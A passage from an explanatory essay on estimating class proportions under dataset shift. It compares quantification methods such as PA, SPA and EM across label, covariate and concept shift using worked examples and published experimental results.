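| SPA | 117% (100% after clipping) |

PA is exact because the classifier's outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 are still the correct shares of positives in the two groups. AC and SPA fail because they rely on rates from the training data, where group A contained 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. In this batch, it contains 97% of the positives and 69% of the negatives. AC and SPA would give the right answer with these new rates, but calculating them requires labels.

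### One batch, two possible answers

No correction can be right in every case, because different shifts can produce the same unlabelled data. In the earlier label-shift batch, 680 items were in group A, 320 were in group B, and 80% of the batch was positive. Covariate shift could produce the same group sizes, but 60.8% of the batch would then be positive. SPA estimates 80% and PA estimates 60.8% under either shift.

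Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, group A must make up between 20% and 80% of a large batch, so a share of 90%, which produces the estimate of 117%, means something else has changed. Clipping the estimate to 100% hides this. More groups allow a stricter check. In the earlier example with outputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle group contains 40% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, so it must make up about 40% of any large batch under label shift.

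Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it allows any mix of groups. Concept shift may be undetectable in unlabelled data, because those data stay the same when only the definition of "positive" changes.

A few labels from the new batch would help distinguish label shift from covariate shift. With 680 items in group A and 320 in group B, group B is 50% positive after label shift but 20% positive after covariate shift. A random sample of 50 items from group B should therefore contain about 25 positives after label shift and 10 after covariate shift.

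Knowing how the data arise also helps identify the kind of shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) associates label shift with predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. Both main examples in the 2014 paper look more like predicting effects from causes, since a car's characteristics determine its rating and a mother's health affects her baby's weight.

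### When the plain average is enough

In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), Dirk Tasche shows that, in theory, class proportions under covariate shift can be estimated simply by averaging the true probabilities p(y|x) over the new batch. This is PA with a perfect probability model. It also requires that the new batch contain no kinds of items absent from the training distribution.

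Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile" because it can hold for the full set of features but fail for a simplified version of them. Suppose group A consists of two kinds of items, one 90% positive and the other 70% positive, in equal numbers in training. A classifier that cannot tell them apart outputs 0.8 for both. If all of group A's items in the new batch are of the second kind, the true prevalence is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%, but PA still gives 74%.

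The tree's predicted label leaves out much of the information in a car's features, even if those features together determine its rating. The car rental company could try to correct its count by assuming that each label is as reliable as it was in training. In Bella and colleagues' training data, 74% of the cars labelled "unacceptable" were unacceptable, as were 48% of the others. Applying those shares to the new batch gives an estimate of 61% unacceptable, but the true figure is 32%.

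Tasche states in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) that a simplified description of the features preserves covariate shift for every permissible new batch if and only if it keeps all the information the features contain about the class. The true probability p(y|x) meets this condition, but a yes-or-no label generally does not.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* also covers importance weighting, an alternative that does not use a classifier's probabilities. It gives each training item a weight that reflects how much more or less common such items have become. In the batch with 90% in group A, the weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for group A and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for group B. The training data contain 400 positives in group A and 100 in group B, so the estimate is (400 × 1.8 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,000, or 74%. The weights are much harder to estimate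 with many features, and Tasche warns that weighting can complicate the procedure considerably.

### What the 2014 experiments tested

The regression experiments do not match the assumption behind them. Bella and colleagues say that p(y|x) stays the same, because they exclude concept drift, and that p(x|y) changes whenever the distribution does. But they created the shift by selecting test items by output value. Items with the same value had about the same chance of selection whatever their features, which keeps p(x|y) fixed and generally changes p(y|x).

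It follows from the definitions that label shift changes p(y|x) unless the features determine the output completely. In the two-group example, when label shift raised the overall share of positives from 50% to 80%, the share within group A also rose, from 80% to about 94%.

The same happens with numerical outputs. In the earlier example, mothers with identical recorded features have babies weighing 2 kg or 3 kg in equal numbers. If the sampling puts one-third of the lighter babies and two-thirds of the heavier ones into the test batch, the average weight is 2.67 kg there and 2.33 kg in the training set. Even the best possible model of the training data would then underestimate the test average by a third of a kilogram.

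The 2014 results therefore show how the methods perform under label shift in a numerical output. They provide little evidence about covariate shift, where a model that predicts the right average for each kind of item also gives the right average for the batch. Regress and sum (RS) would then need no correction, and bins with an alpha of 5 could make the estimate worse. Restoring the spread of the predictions could still help, because they would still bunch together.

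The maternity example probably has the same mismatch. The authors expect the risk factors to have similar effects in both groups of women, which describes covariate shift, but the average birth weights of 2.50 and 3.39 kg are close to the 2.55 and 3.34 kg obtained in the experiments by sampling the same dataset by output.

The 2010 paper's tests match its method more closely. González, Moreo and Sebastiani list them among those that used label shift, the kind of shift SPA is meant for.

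### Tests with several kinds of shift

González, Moreo and Sebastiani compared six methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. The six were CC, AC, PA, SPA, expectation-maximization (EM) and DyS, a relative of Forman's mixture model that matches histograms of the classifier's probabilities. They dropped a seventh method, Sample Mean Matching, after proving that it is equivalent to SPA.

Each method used a logistic regression classifier trained on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in batches of 500. The table shows average errors in percentage points when half of the training reviews were positive.

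| What changed in the new batch | CC | AC | PA | SPA | DyS | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Positive reviews rose to 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Electronics in training, books in the batch | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Both | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |

SPA was much better than PA when only the proportions changed, but worse when only the products changed. EM was the best method in the first case and the worst in the second. When the proportions and the products both changed completely, every method was off by about 19 points or more. The adjusted methods did better when the products changed only partially. When the share of books rose by 50 points and positive reviews rose to 75%, SPA was off by 3.2 points and PA by 11.3.

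In a separate label-shift experiment, the share of positives in the training data ranged from 2% to 98%. When that share differed from the share in the batch by about 50 points, SPA was off by about 4 points, AC by 9 and PA by 16. Most of AC's disadvantage came from training sets where one class made up only 2% of the reviews, which made the error rates hard to estimate.

PA was off by 11 points on average in that experiment even when the proportions had not changed. This may be because of the tuning, which could give both classes equal weight in training to improve results across many proportions. Equal weighting would spoil the calibration that PA needs when one class is rare.

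González, Moreo and Sebastiani conclude that PA is advisable under covariate shift only if the class proportions are unlikely to change much, which seems too strong. In the two-group example, covariate shift raises the prevalence from 50% to 74% and PA is still exact. The experiment changed the proportions by sampling reviews by label within each product category, which changes p(y|x). This combined a change of products with label shift, so the experiment did not test a change in proportions caused by covariate shift alone.

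#### When only part of a class changes

A class may contain hidden subclasses that become more or less common. For example, ecologists often group plankton species into broader classes, and a class may grow when only one of its species multiplies. González, Moreo and Sebastiani call this local covariate shift. They simulated it by adding or removing positive book reviews while keeping the other reviews in the same proportions to one another.

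The adjusted methods generally got worse because the positives no longer had the same mix of features as in training. For example, suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 20% and detects 90% of easy positives and 50% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common in training, its true positive rate there is 70%. If a new batch is 40% positive and all its positives are hard, CC estimates 32%, but AC estimates (0.32 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 24%, which is further from the true proportion.

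CC and PA did better in this experiment than under ordinary label shift, but only by luck. When positives became rare, both methods tended to overestimate their proportion. Most of the remaining positives were electronics reviews, which the classifier missed more often, and this offset part of the overestimate.

If the training data have labels for the subclasses, the problem may reduce to ordinary label shift. A quantifier could then estimate the proportion of each subclass and add up the proportions within each class.

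#### When the meaning of a class changes

To simulate concept shift, the researchers changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive, while keeping the five ratings equally common. If two or more stars count as positive in training but only five stars count in the new batch, the true share of positive reviews falls from 80% to 20%, even though the reviews stay the same. A quantifier that was perfect under the old definition would still estimate 80%, which is 60 points too high.

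All six methods got worse as the definitions moved further apart. In a variant where the share of positives also rose from 50% to 75%, PA sometimes improved because the change in definition offset its usual underestimate. González, Moreo and Sebastiani warn against crediting a method for such accidental improvements. They know of no quantification method designed for concept shift, and argue that handling it requires new information, such as fresh labels.

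### Calibration after a shift

Bella and colleagues observe in a footnote to the 2014 paper that RS would be optimal if the model were perfectly calibrated for the test set, but that calibrating it for the training set "may be useless" after a shift. Alejandro Moreo proves a version of the first point for two-class problems in the 2025 paper *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, which also shows that the three tasks in its title are equivalent.

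The proofs assume a tool that performs one of the tasks perfectly, even on selected parts of the new batch. For example, on the label-shift batch, a perfect accuracy predictor would predict 94% accuracy for the items labelled positive and 50% for those labelled negative. So 640 of the 680 items labelled positive are positive, as are 160 of the 320 labelled negative, for a total of 800 positives. A perfect quantifier could calibrate a classifier by estimating the share of positives among items with the same score.

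Real methods may not work on parts of a batch. SPA is exact for the label-shift batch as a whole, but it estimates 133% for group A alone and −33% for group B alone, when the true shares are 94% and 50%. Moreo tried applying SPA's rescaling to each item's probability, then adjusted the results to stay between 0 and 1. This calibrator had the worst average rank of 16 methods in the label-shift tests.

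Moreo also tested quantifiers under both main kinds of shift, with batches of 250 items:

- **Label shift:** The tests used ten standard datasets and four types of classifier, with the share of positives varying at random between 0% and 100%. SPA had the second-best average rank of 13 methods, behind KDEy, a newer method that matches distributions of probabilities.
- **Covariate shift:** The tests used three language models trained on reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp, and gradually replaced the reviews in the batches with ones from another site. PA did best among the established quantifiers. TransCal, a calibration method designed for covariate shift, did best overall when Moreo averaged its probabilities.

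The two rankings were almost the reverse of each other, and TransCal came last under label shift. The covariate-shift tests are seriously limited, however, because all three review collections are half positive, so the true share of positive reviews stayed close to 50% in every batch. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of only about 2.5 points. The tests therefore show which methods stay steady when the reviews change, but not which can track a change in the share of positive reviews.

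One method, Difference of Confidence (DoC), did fairly well under both shifts. DoC, which Moreo adapted for quantification, uses practice batches to learn how a classifier's accuracy varies with its average confidence. But in the label-shift tests, these batches simulated label shift, so they gave DoC some information about the type of shift in the test data.

The calibration results only partly support the 2014 footnote. The four specialised calibrators Moreo chose as references all did better on average than Platt scaling under label shift, but none did under covariate shift. Platt scaling is a standard method fitted to labelled data from the training distribution. Calibration on the training data is also still useful as the starting point for EM under label shift.

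### Using a quantifier to detect shift

Bella and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a quantifier could show when a distribution is shifting and by how much. An organisation could then revise or retrain its model without waiting for performance to decline, which can have other causes. Moreo describes a related use for a classifier that reads lung X-rays. If a pandemic makes a disease more common, an estimate of its new prevalence could help doctors recalibrate the classifier.

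A quantifier is better at detecting that the data have changed than at identifying how. If the share of items in group A rises from 50% to 68%, SPA's estimate rises from 50% to 80%. This rise correctly indicates a change under either label shift or covariate shift, but its size is right only under label shift.

Rescaling magnifies real changes and random errors equally, so it does not make the alarm more sensitive. In the two-group example with batches of 100 items, SPA's random error is typically 6.7 points, so a change of less than about 13 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

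Concept shift goes undetected if the items themselves stay the same. A change in the mix of items can also go undetected if it leaves the average probability unchanged. In the example with outputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, equal numbers of items could move from the two outer groups to the middle one without changing PA or SPA. Comparing the whole distribution of outputs with that of the training data would reveal this shift.
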